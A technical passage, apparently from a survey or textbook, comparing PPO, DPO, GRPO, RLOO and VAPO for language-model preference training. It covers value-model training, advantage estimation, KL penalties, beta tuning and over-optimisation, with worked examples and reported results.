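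If both methods start from the same public dataset, the data doesn't affect the comparison, because PPO's reward model needs pairs too. It does matter when developers follow the DPO paper's advice and build pairs from their own starting model's responses. If a reward model labels those pairs, the compute per pair is $6F$ for training the reward model, $2F$ for sampling, $2F$ for scoring and $20F$ for three epochs of DPO, or $30F$ in all. The PPO recipe of Ivison and colleagues came to $17F$. Sampling the two responses is the slowest step, for the same reason as in PPO.

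*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO on an image generator and, unusually, counts the time DPO spends generating and scoring images as well as training on them. The experiment matched the two methods' total time by design, at 2.99 hours for DPO and 2.92 for GRPO on eight A100s, so the totals don't show which method is faster. Doubling and then tripling the sampling raised DPO's total to 5.33 and then 7.66 hours, an increase of about 2.34 hours each time. The remaining 0.65 hours of the original 2.99 did not grow. If that remainder was training time, generating and scoring the images took nearly four fifths of DPO's original total, all of which a comparison of training steps alone would leave out.

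Sampling is nevertheless more efficient for DPO than the same amount would be inside PPO. The model that writes the responses doesn't change during sampling, so any number of GPUs can generate at once, in batches as large as memory allows, without waiting for an update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that versions of DPO that refresh their samples during training can also generate fully in parallel between refreshes, whereas the paper treats GRPO's sampling and updates as having to be synchronized.

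DPO can also reuse the same pairs across many runs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) lists 1,578 H100-hours of DPO training for one 8-billion-parameter model on one dataset, and another 500 for evaluating the results. That is about ten times the compute of a single PPO run in the academic papers above, so thorough tuning can take a lot of compute even with DPO. But all of those runs could use the same stored responses, while a PPO search over as many settings would have to sample new responses for each one.

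## Training the value model

PPO's loss contains an advantage for every token, but the reward model scores only finished responses. A score of 1 for a 500-token answer doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a maths solution in which the model always reaches the right answer after one decisive step. Most steps in the paper's sample of solutions barely changed the chance of success. The value model predicts the final reward before and after each token, and accurate predictions would identify the tokens that mattered. The value model accounts for almost all of PPO's extra memory and is hard to train well.

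### From one reward to an advantage per token

In PPO-based RLHF, the reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\begin{cases}r_\phi(x,y)&\text{if }t=T\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The first term is the KL penalty. Some newer implementations, including the one in *VinePPO*, put it directly into the loss, so every reward before the last token is zero.

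Write $V_t$ for the value model's prediction just before token $t$, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and set $V_{T+1}=0$ because no reward follows the end. The temporal-difference error is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_{t+1}-V_t$$

It measures how much the outlook improved when the policy added token $t$. The discount $\gamma$ would make later rewards count for less, but RLHF normally sets it to 1. If the value model were perfect, $\delta_t$ would be an unbiased estimate of the advantage. Real value models are imperfect, so PPO combines this error with the errors of later tokens:

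$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues developed this method, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), for simulated robots learning to walk (*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, 2015). The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later errors count.

Take a correct response of three tokens with rewards 0, 0 and 1 and predicted values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and ignore the KL penalty. With $\gamma=1$:

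| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value predicted before the token | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Temporal-difference error | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=0.95$ | 0.756 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Advantage, $\lambda=1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The program computes the advantages backwards from the last token. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage is 0.4 for token 3, which is just its own error, $0.1+0.95\times0.4=0.48$ for token 2, and $0.3+0.95\times0.48=0.756$ for token 1. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and each advantage is the final reward minus the value predicted before that token.

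### What a wrong value does to the update

Suppose the value model had predicted 1.5 instead of 0.5 before token 2. With $\lambda=0.95$, that token's advantage falls from 0.48 to −0.52, and the optimiser makes the token less likely even though the response was correct. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which looks equally bad.

Over many samples, however, the error at $\lambda=1$ averages out. Whichever token the policy picks at that point, its advantage is too low by the same amount, and subtracting a constant from all the options has no effect on the average gradient. A wrong value only adds noise. With a smaller $\lambda$, predictions made after the token also enter the advantage. For a response whose only reward is a final score $R$, the formula becomes

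$$\hat A_t=\lambda^{T-t}R+(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V_{t+l}-V_t$$

The predictions in the sum depend on which token the policy picked. If two tokens lead to equally good answers but the value model overrates everything that follows one of them, the policy will shift towards that token. Schulman and colleagues considered this kind of bias worse than noise because further sampling won't correct it.

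The weight on the real reward, $\lambda^{T-t}$, also shrinks with distance from the end of the response. At $\lambda=0.95$ it is 0.90 for the first token of the three-token example, but 0.006 for a token 100 places from the end. The training signal for early tokens in a long response therefore comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions.

### The value loss and its settings

The value model, with weights $\psi$, trains alongside the policy by regression on the rollouts:

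$$\mathcal{L}_V(\psi)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\psi(x,y_{<t})-G_t)^2\big]$$

The simplest target $G_t$ is the sum of the rewards from token $t$ onwards, which in the example is 1 at all three tokens. Many implementations use $\hat A_t+V_t$ instead. With $\lambda=0.95$, this gives targets of 0.956, 0.98 and 1, and the value model partly learns from its own earlier predictions.

A developer has to choose several settings besides $\lambda$. The value model usually starts as a copy of the reward model, which already outputs a single number, or of the SFT model with a new output layer. It is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If the value model shares a backbone with the policy, it is hard to train it first or at a different speed, because any change to the shared weights also changes the policy.

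Value clipping limits how far a prediction can move on one batch. The loss uses the larger of two squared errors, one for the new prediction and one for the same prediction clipped to within, say, 0.2 of the old one. With that limit, if the old prediction was 0.2 and the target is 1, the gradient becomes zero once the new prediction passes 0.4. It isn't clear that clipping helps. In *Back to Basics*, a study from Cohere, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) switched it off for both the policy and the value model and saw no meaningful effect on the reward.

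The value model commonly has its own learning rate. Two 2025 papers from ByteDance used $2\times10^{-6}$ for the value model and $10^{-6}$ for the policy, because the value model's predictions have to keep up with a changing policy. Both papers also added a warm-up in which only the value model trains, and this warm-up made far more difference than the other settings.

### A biased start

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to solve competition maths problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. A program scored each answer 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. With standard PPO settings, the responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The score did not depend on length, so the cause had to be in the training procedure.

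Yuan and colleagues initialised their value model from a reward model, as is usual, and concluded that the resulting bias in its predictions pushed the policy towards short responses. A reward model is trained to score complete responses, and it tends to give an unfinished one a low score that rises as the text nears its end. When it is used as a value model, its predictions therefore climb from token to token, so most temporal-difference errors are positive whatever the outcome. If the predictions climb by 0.001 per token and the λ used in advantage estimation is 0.95, the advantage of a token far from the end is inflated by about $0.001/(1-0.95)=0.02$. The inflation is smaller for tokens close to the end because fewer errors follow them. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they plotted advantage against position, with the earliest tokens favoured most.

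Their remedy is value pretraining. Before PPO starts, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it and train the value model on the actual returns until its loss is low. The loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast phase as the predictions settling into the right range, and the slow phase as the model learning which tokens help. Stopping after the fast phase is not enough. After 100 steps of PPO, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting in the longest run. After value pretraining, response length no longer collapsed, which is good evidence for the diagnosis.

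### Long responses

Pretraining corrects the value model's starting point, but the model must also keep learning during PPO. With $\lambda=0.95$ in its targets, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens of a long response, and the value model mostly fits its own predictions. Yuan and colleagues therefore used $\lambda=1$ for the value model's targets and kept a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. They call the combination of this change and pretraining VC-PPO.

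With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. In their introduction, Yuan and colleagues compare the 5.6% with a score of about 49%, but the higher score comes from runs with a limit of about 16,000 tokens.

The ablation of the split $\lambda$ is hard to interpret. The run without the split scores 29.4% on AIME, the same as a run in a different table that used $\lambda=1$ for both models, and the two also match on a second benchmark. If they are the same run, the ablation shows that the policy benefits from a $\lambda$ slightly below 1, but doesn't test whether the value model needs $\lambda=1$.

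Earlier studies found that $\lambda=1$ was best for the policy as well. Ahmadian and colleagues tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a dialogue task, and the reward rose with each increase. Kazemnejad and colleagues searched between 0.95 and 1 on maths problems and settled on 1. These findings may be compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. The responses in the earlier studies were much shorter, so there was less noise to remove. Neither study pretrained the value model as Yuan and colleagues did, so relying on its predictions probably introduced more bias.

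*VAPO* (2025), from much the same ByteDance team, adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $\ell$ with the formula $\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,\ell}$, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At either length, the real reward still reaches the first token with a weight of only about two in a billion. The early tokens therefore depend on the value model's predictions, but over a stretch of roughly 5% of the response instead of a fixed 20 or so tokens.

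### How accurate the predictions are

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured the value model's errors. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, after an extensive search over PPO's settings. To find the true value at each reasoning step, they had the policy continue from that point 256 times and took the share of correct answers. The value model's predictions were often far off, and it sometimes rated hopeless partial solutions as good or good ones as hopeless. At best, about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value. When it had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training.

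The usual diagnostic, explained variance, didn't reveal any of this. It measures the share of the variation in returns that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across their tasks, which normally indicates a well-trained value model. A model could reach such a score mainly by telling easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing between two next steps on the same problem. The errors also grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the value model memorises common openings and can't generalise to the more varied steps that follow.

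Their own method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with sampling. At the start of each reasoning step, the current policy writes nine continuations, and their average reward serves as the value. These continuations don't train the policy directly. A solution with ten steps needs about 90 of them, so an iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by a factor of 1.5 for the larger model and 3 for the smaller. All settings except the value estimate were the same, so better credit assignment seems worth the extra computation on these problems. However, responses were at most 1,024 tokens long, and the computation needed for the continuations would rise steeply for reasoning that runs to many thousands of tokens.

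### A baseline from several rollouts

RLOO and GRPO, the critic-free methods, differ in how they compute a baseline from the $k$ responses to a prompt. In RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses:

$$\hat A^{(i)}_{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

Every token in the response gets this same advantage, and the policy takes an ordinary gradient step. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

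$$\hat A^{(i)}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_k)}$$

It then uses PPO's clipped loss, and the standard version adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward.

If one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the correct response an advantage of 1 and the others −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Zeng and colleagues note that RLOO's estimate is unbiased. GRPO includes a response's own reward in its baseline, which Kazemnejad and colleagues object to, but with $k$ responses per prompt this alone only multiplies every advantage by $(k-1)/k$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which has a larger effect because it gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all the responses succeed or nearly all fail.

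These methods avoid the value model's memory use and training passes, along with the settings and failures described above, but they need several rollouts per prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that GRPO often uses far more rollouts per prompt than PPO. The total need not increase if each batch uses fewer prompts, since 512 rollouts take about as long to generate from 64 prompts as from 512. Using fewer prompts may even help. *VAPO*, which has a value model, scored 60 on AIME when it sampled 512 prompts 16 times each and 55 without this grouping.

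If all the responses to a prompt get the same reward, though, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. With eight rollouts per prompt and a success rate of 90%, this happens 43% of the time. *Rewarding the Unlikely* collects samples with nonzero advantages in a buffer and updates the policy only when the buffer is full, so training has to generate more samples than it uses. PPO can still learn from such a prompt if the value model's predictions change during the response.

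Ahmadian and colleagues argue that RLHF does not need per-token values. A pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its gradients are far less noisy than those of a robot controller that starts at random, and the only real reward comes at the last token. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), with GPT-4 judging the outputs against reference responses from the datasets. The base models were Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B.

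| Win rate, % | Value model | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 rollouts | no | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 rollouts | no | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | no | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | no | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

REINFORCE here subtracts the average of all rewards so far and needs only one rollout per prompt, yet it beat PPO in all three columns. PPO's result with Llama is suspicious because its dialogue responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so that run may have gone wrong. Vanilla policy gradient (fourth row) keeps the learned value model but sets $\lambda=1$ and removes clipping, and it closed most of the gap between PPO and REINFORCE. This suggests that PPO lost more from how it used the value model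 than from having one.

PPO uses a value model, but online training doesn't require one. RLOO and GRPO sample from the current policy and, like DPO, avoid the value model by comparing whole responses. A developer who lacks the resources to train a second model, or doesn't want to tune one, can therefore still train online, but has to generate responses during training. A limitation of all three methods is that they don't estimate which tokens in a response deserved the credit.

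### The case for keeping it

That limitation matters most for long reasoning, where one wrong step can ruin an answer. *VAPO* gives three reasons to keep a value model: it can assign credit to individual tokens, its estimates are less noisy than whole-response rewards, and what it learns on one prompt carries over to others. Besta and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in a survey of earlier work, without new experiments.

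The experiments with long responses favour a value model if it is trained carefully. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens and the same setup, VC-PPO scored 48.8% on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9%. The GRPO baseline was weak, since DeepSeek had reported 47% with GRPO on a Qwen 32B model, although with different training data. The two methods scored within a point of each other on science questions and programming.

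*VAPO* reached 60 on the same exam, in three runs that all peaked at 60 to 61 and with no crashes. The best critic-free result it cites is 50, for DAPO, a method developed from GRPO. Removing one component at a time gave these scores:

| Component removed from *VAPO* | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for the value model | 33 |
| $\lambda$ adjusted to response length | 45 |
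| Higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Several rollouts per prompt | 55 |

The three largest drops in score come from removing components that concern the value model or how the policy uses it. Without value pretraining, the system does far worse than GRPO, which has no value model. Part of the ten-point lead over DAPO comes from the extra imitation of correct responses, which doesn't involve the value model. Without that component, the lead shrinks to four points, about one problem on a 30-problem exam. *VAPO* also mentions Open-Reasoner-Zero, which kept a value model and used plain returns instead of GAE, but did only about as well as methods without a value model.

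All of this evidence comes from maths problems with checkable answers and responses thousands of tokens long. The results of Ahmadian and colleagues suggest the opposite for the shorter dialogues and summaries on which Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO.

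## Controlling drift from the reference model

PPO and DPO share an objective with a single β, but in practice the same value doesn't suit both methods. Ivison and colleagues tuned β for each method on the same two datasets and chose 0.05 for PPO and 0.01 for DPO. In PPO, β multiplies the drift measured on the policy's own responses. DPO doesn't take this measurement, and its β determines how far apart the two log-ratios of a pair must be before the pair stops contributing to the gradient.

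### The penalty in PPO

PPO-based RLHF subtracts β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model from each token's reward. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the log-ratio is $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), so with β = 0.05 the token's reward falls by 0.035. A 300-token response that averages 0.1 nats per token has a total penalty of 1.5. To end up with the same total reward as a response with no drift, it has to score 1.5 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that difference means people would prefer it 82% of the time.

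Because the policy generates the rollouts, the penalty applies to the policy's current outputs. If the policy starts to open every answer with a compliment, the next batch contains those compliments, the reference model assigns them a low probability, and the reward drops.

How strongly a given β limits drift depends on the reward scale, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Some implementations normalise the rewards for this reason. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise theirs, and found their runs fairly robust to differences in range between reward models.

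Most developers keep β fixed. The alternative is an adaptive controller, in which the developer picks a target divergence and the program adjusts β to meet it. In a common version for language models, β changes after each batch according to

$$\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e),\qquad e=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)$$

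so it moves by at most 2% at a time. The controller in the original PPO paper was cruder, doubling or halving the coefficient, and it controlled the distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ instead of the reference model. Ivison and colleagues report that recent implementations have mostly dropped adaptive control. A target is easier to interpret than a coefficient, but the objective then changes during the run.

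### Estimating the divergence

The exact divergence at one token position is a sum over the whole vocabulary. Most programs estimate it from the sampled token alone, using its log-ratio $u=\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The three usual estimators are called k1, k2 and k3. If the vocabulary has two tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the reference model gives each 0.5, the true divergence is 0.193.

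| Estimator | First token sampled | Second token sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1: $u$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2: $u^2/2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3: $e^{-u}-1+u$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The plain log-ratio, k1, is correct on average but noisy, and it can be negative, which a true divergence never is. k3 is also correct on average, but it is never negative and varies only about a third as much here. k2 is slightly biased, and the bias grows as the models move apart.

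A good estimate of the divergence doesn't always give a good gradient. PPO normally subtracts k1 from the reward, which gives the right gradient on average. Some methods instead put the estimator in the loss and differentiate it. k1 then has no effect on average, because the expected gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is zero. k2 gives the correct gradient on fresh samples, even though its estimate of the divergence is biased. k3, which the original GRPO used, gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The two divergences are nearly equal while the policy is close to the reference model, but differ more as it moves away.

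### Too little penalty and too much

With a low β, the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking or over-optimisation. To measure this without paying for thousands of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained a proxy reward model on its labels, optimised against the proxy, and tracked the gold score, which can fall if the proxy is optimised too far.

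With a high β, the policy barely learns. At β = 10, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy favors the higher-reward response by only 52.5 to 47.5.

Xu, Fu and colleagues varied β for both methods in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on Anthropic's dialogues and scored the results with a reward model that was not used in training. They also trained 13-billion-parameter models on APPS, a set of programming problems with test cases.

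| β | PPO, dialogue score | DPO, dialogue score | PPO, problems solved | DPO, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | not possible | 13.0% | not possible |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9% | 12.3% |

PPO did almost as well on dialogue with no penalty, and it lost about half of its gain over the SFT model (0.532) when β rose from 0.1 to 0.2. The penalty may still be needed despite the good result at β = 0. Xu and colleagues kept the checkpoint that scored highest on validation data, which would hide any later collapse, and test cases supplied the reward on the programming problems, so there was no reward model to exploit. DPO's scores hardly changed over this fourfold range.

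Ivison and colleagues found a sharper dependence on β in PPO. With their 13-billion-parameter reward model, average performance dropped substantially as β shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, it held up better. The best result with the larger model came at a smaller β, so they used 0.0325 instead of 0.05. They attribute this to larger reward models being harder to over-optimise, which agrees with earlier work.

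The best β also depended on the test. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 judges the answers, were highest at the lowest β, while accuracy on grade-school maths fell. The reward models had been trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimising the policy more strongly for their scores also raised its scores from GPT-4. Longer training had a similar effect. Over three epochs, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving, but maths accuracy peaked after one epoch and instruction-following after half an epoch.

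### β inside the DPO loss

If the chosen response in a pair has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of −1, then with β = 0.1 the margin is $0.1\times(2-(-1))=0.3$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)\approx0.55$, down from 0.69 at the start of training. A margin of 3 would reduce the loss to about 0.05, but reaching that margin requires a difference of 30 nats between the log-ratios at β = 0.1 and 300 nats at β = 0.01.

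If both responses have 200 tokens and share the change equally, a change of 30 nats means changing each token's probability by about 8%. A change of 300 nats would require the probabilities of tokens in the chosen response to double and those in the rejected response to halve, on average.

The weight on a pair's gradient, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, depends on β in the same way:

| Difference in log-ratios, nats | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.01 |
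|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 300 | about $10^{-13}$ | 0.05 |

β also scales the gradient, but optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients, so this has little effect on step size. β mainly changes how far the policy must move from the reference model before a pair's weight fades. How far the policy actually moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, and a run with a low β may end while most pairs still have nearly their full weight.

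Drift also depends on the labels. If 75% of people prefer one response and the dataset contains many judgements of the same pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, which is a log-ratio difference of 11 nats at β = 0.1. Most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. Without an opposing judgement, the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β, so only the other pairs, the limits of the network and the end of training limit how far the policy drifts.

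### Responses outside the dataset

In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the DPO loss put no direct limit on C, because no pair contained it. Xu and colleagues build a theorem on this gap. Every policy that PPO can reach by optimising a reward model that fits the data also minimises the DPO loss, but the reverse is false. Their counterexample also has one pair, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$, but here the reference model never produces the third action:

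| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO optimum | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The PPO optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO can move probability to a response that the reference model never produces. For example, the training data might contain only one comparison, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$, while the reference model gives these two responses equal probability and a third response, $y_3$, zero probability. If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$. This is zero whenever $b=0$ and $a>0$, so the policy can give $y_1$ probability 0.1 and $y_3$ probability 0.9 without increasing the loss. In PPO, the KL penalty for this policy would be infinite because the reference model gives $y_3$ zero probability.

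The example depends heavily on a probability of exactly zero, which a real language model never outputs. Suppose instead that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million, and that the reward model wrongly scores $y_3$ 2 points above $y_1$. With β = 0.1, the optimum of PPO's objective multiplies the odds of $y_3$ against $y_1$ by $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million, and puts 99.9% on $y_3$. The KL penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but a large enough reward error can outweigh it. A real PPO run might still avoid $y_3$ because it never samples it.

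The result of DPO also depends on its starting point, the reference model, and $b$ approaches zero only as training continues indefinitely. If every response had its own independent score before the softmax, a DPO step would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ also started with equal probabilities, training would move the model towards the PPO optimum, and the probability of $y_3$ would shrink.

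A neural network uses the same weights to compute the probability of every response, so a training step that makes one response less likely can make an unrelated one more likely. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses, using a dataset that covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

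Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran a test closer to normal practice. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step of a tree. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrations, then trained it on a single preference pair with DPO or one of two related losses. All three losses moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data. DPO's results varied between runs, and in some runs the preferred sequence kept much of its probability.

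Training from a fine-tuned starting point can therefore reach policies like the one in the counterexample, though not reliably. Rafailov and colleagues also deliberately chose an extreme case, with only one preference pair. A language model trains on tens of thousands of pairs for one to three epochs at a low learning rate, which limits how far it can drift from the reference model. But those limits aren't always enough, since a DPO model that Xu and colleagues trained on competitive programming wrote meaningless code after one epoch.

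### Over-optimisation in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues also measured drift in language models. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with seven values of β for each of three losses. Besides DPO, they used IPO, which penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, and SLiC, whose loss is zero once the margin reaches a target. GPT-4 then compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

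A lower β led to a higher KL divergence under all three losses, so β influences drift in DPO even without a penalty on new responses. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Most runs with a low β did best after a quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. The smallest model drifted furthest and started to deteriorate almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower than DPO at the same β, as expected from a loss with a finite target.

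Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a single peak could be noise. But the rise and fall appeared across losses and model sizes, and again when a different model, Gemma 2 2B, was trained with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogues.

The win rates also followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning against a reward model:

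$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the peak is at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The fit is good evidence of a peak but weak evidence for this particular curve.

A developer can't find the peak win rate by watching DPO's training statistics. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a clear relationship with the win rate. To know when to stop, the developer has to generate responses from several checkpoints and have them judged. PPO produces responses, rewards and a KL estimate in every batch, but the rewards can also mislead because they come from a reward model that the policy may be exploiting.

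### Why chosen responses become less likely

Rafailov and colleagues show that the fall in the chosen responses' probability, which Lambert warned about, is partly unavoidable under the usual recipe. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so these resemble samples from it. Their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\Big]=-\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

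which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the policy changes in any direction. On the summaries, the win rate first improved while the chosen responses became less likely, then deteriorated when they fell further. A moderate fall is therefore no sign of failure. The lost probability goes to responses that nobody labelled, and those may be better or worse than the chosen ones.

More worryingly, DPO can make the best response less likely and a worse one more likely. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) construct a case in which this happens even with unlimited data, correct labels and a reference model that gives every response the same probability. It happens because the policy can't represent the true preferences. The derivation of DPO excludes this possibility by assuming that $\pi$ can be any distribution.

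In their example three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has a single weight $\theta$, which gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At $\theta=0$ the policy is uniform and its average reward is 1. Nearly all comparisons in the dataset are between the first and third responses. The first is better, so DPO raises $\theta$ until $\beta\theta$ matches the reward gap of 1. With β = 2 this happens at $\theta=0.5$:

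| | Reward | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 1 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Second response | 2 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Third response | 0 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Raising the probability of the first response necessarily lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. Optimising the shared objective with the true rewards would move $\theta$ in the opposite direction, because the average reward weights each response by how often the policy produces it. DPO weights each response by how often it appears in the comparisons, so it would also have moved $\theta$ in the right direction if most pairs had compared the first response with the second.

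The comparison favours RLHF by assuming that the reward model has learned the true rewards. It might not learn them from a finite dataset with so few comparisons involving the second response. A one-weight policy is also much simpler than a language model, although even a large model has far fewer weights than possible responses. The general theory of Gopalan and colleagues covers only large values of β, which keep the policy near the reference model, whereas developers typically use 0.1 or less.

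Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds two trainable numbers per pair to account for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. This is better evidence that the method works than that their diagnosis is correct, because extra variables could help for other reasons. The large gain is also surprising, because Ivison and colleagues tried 14 preference datasets and none changed their factuality score by more than a point.

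### How much tuning DPO needs

The DPO paper claimed that the method needs almost no tuning. Ivison and colleagues tried three values of β (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001) and three learning rates ($5\times10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-8}$) for DPO. They chose β = 0.01 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, as earlier work had recommended. That β is a tenth of the DPO paper's default, and the learning rate is half the default. For PPO, they tried four values of β, the largest only five times the smallest, but also varied the batch size, the number of rollouts and the number of updates per batch.

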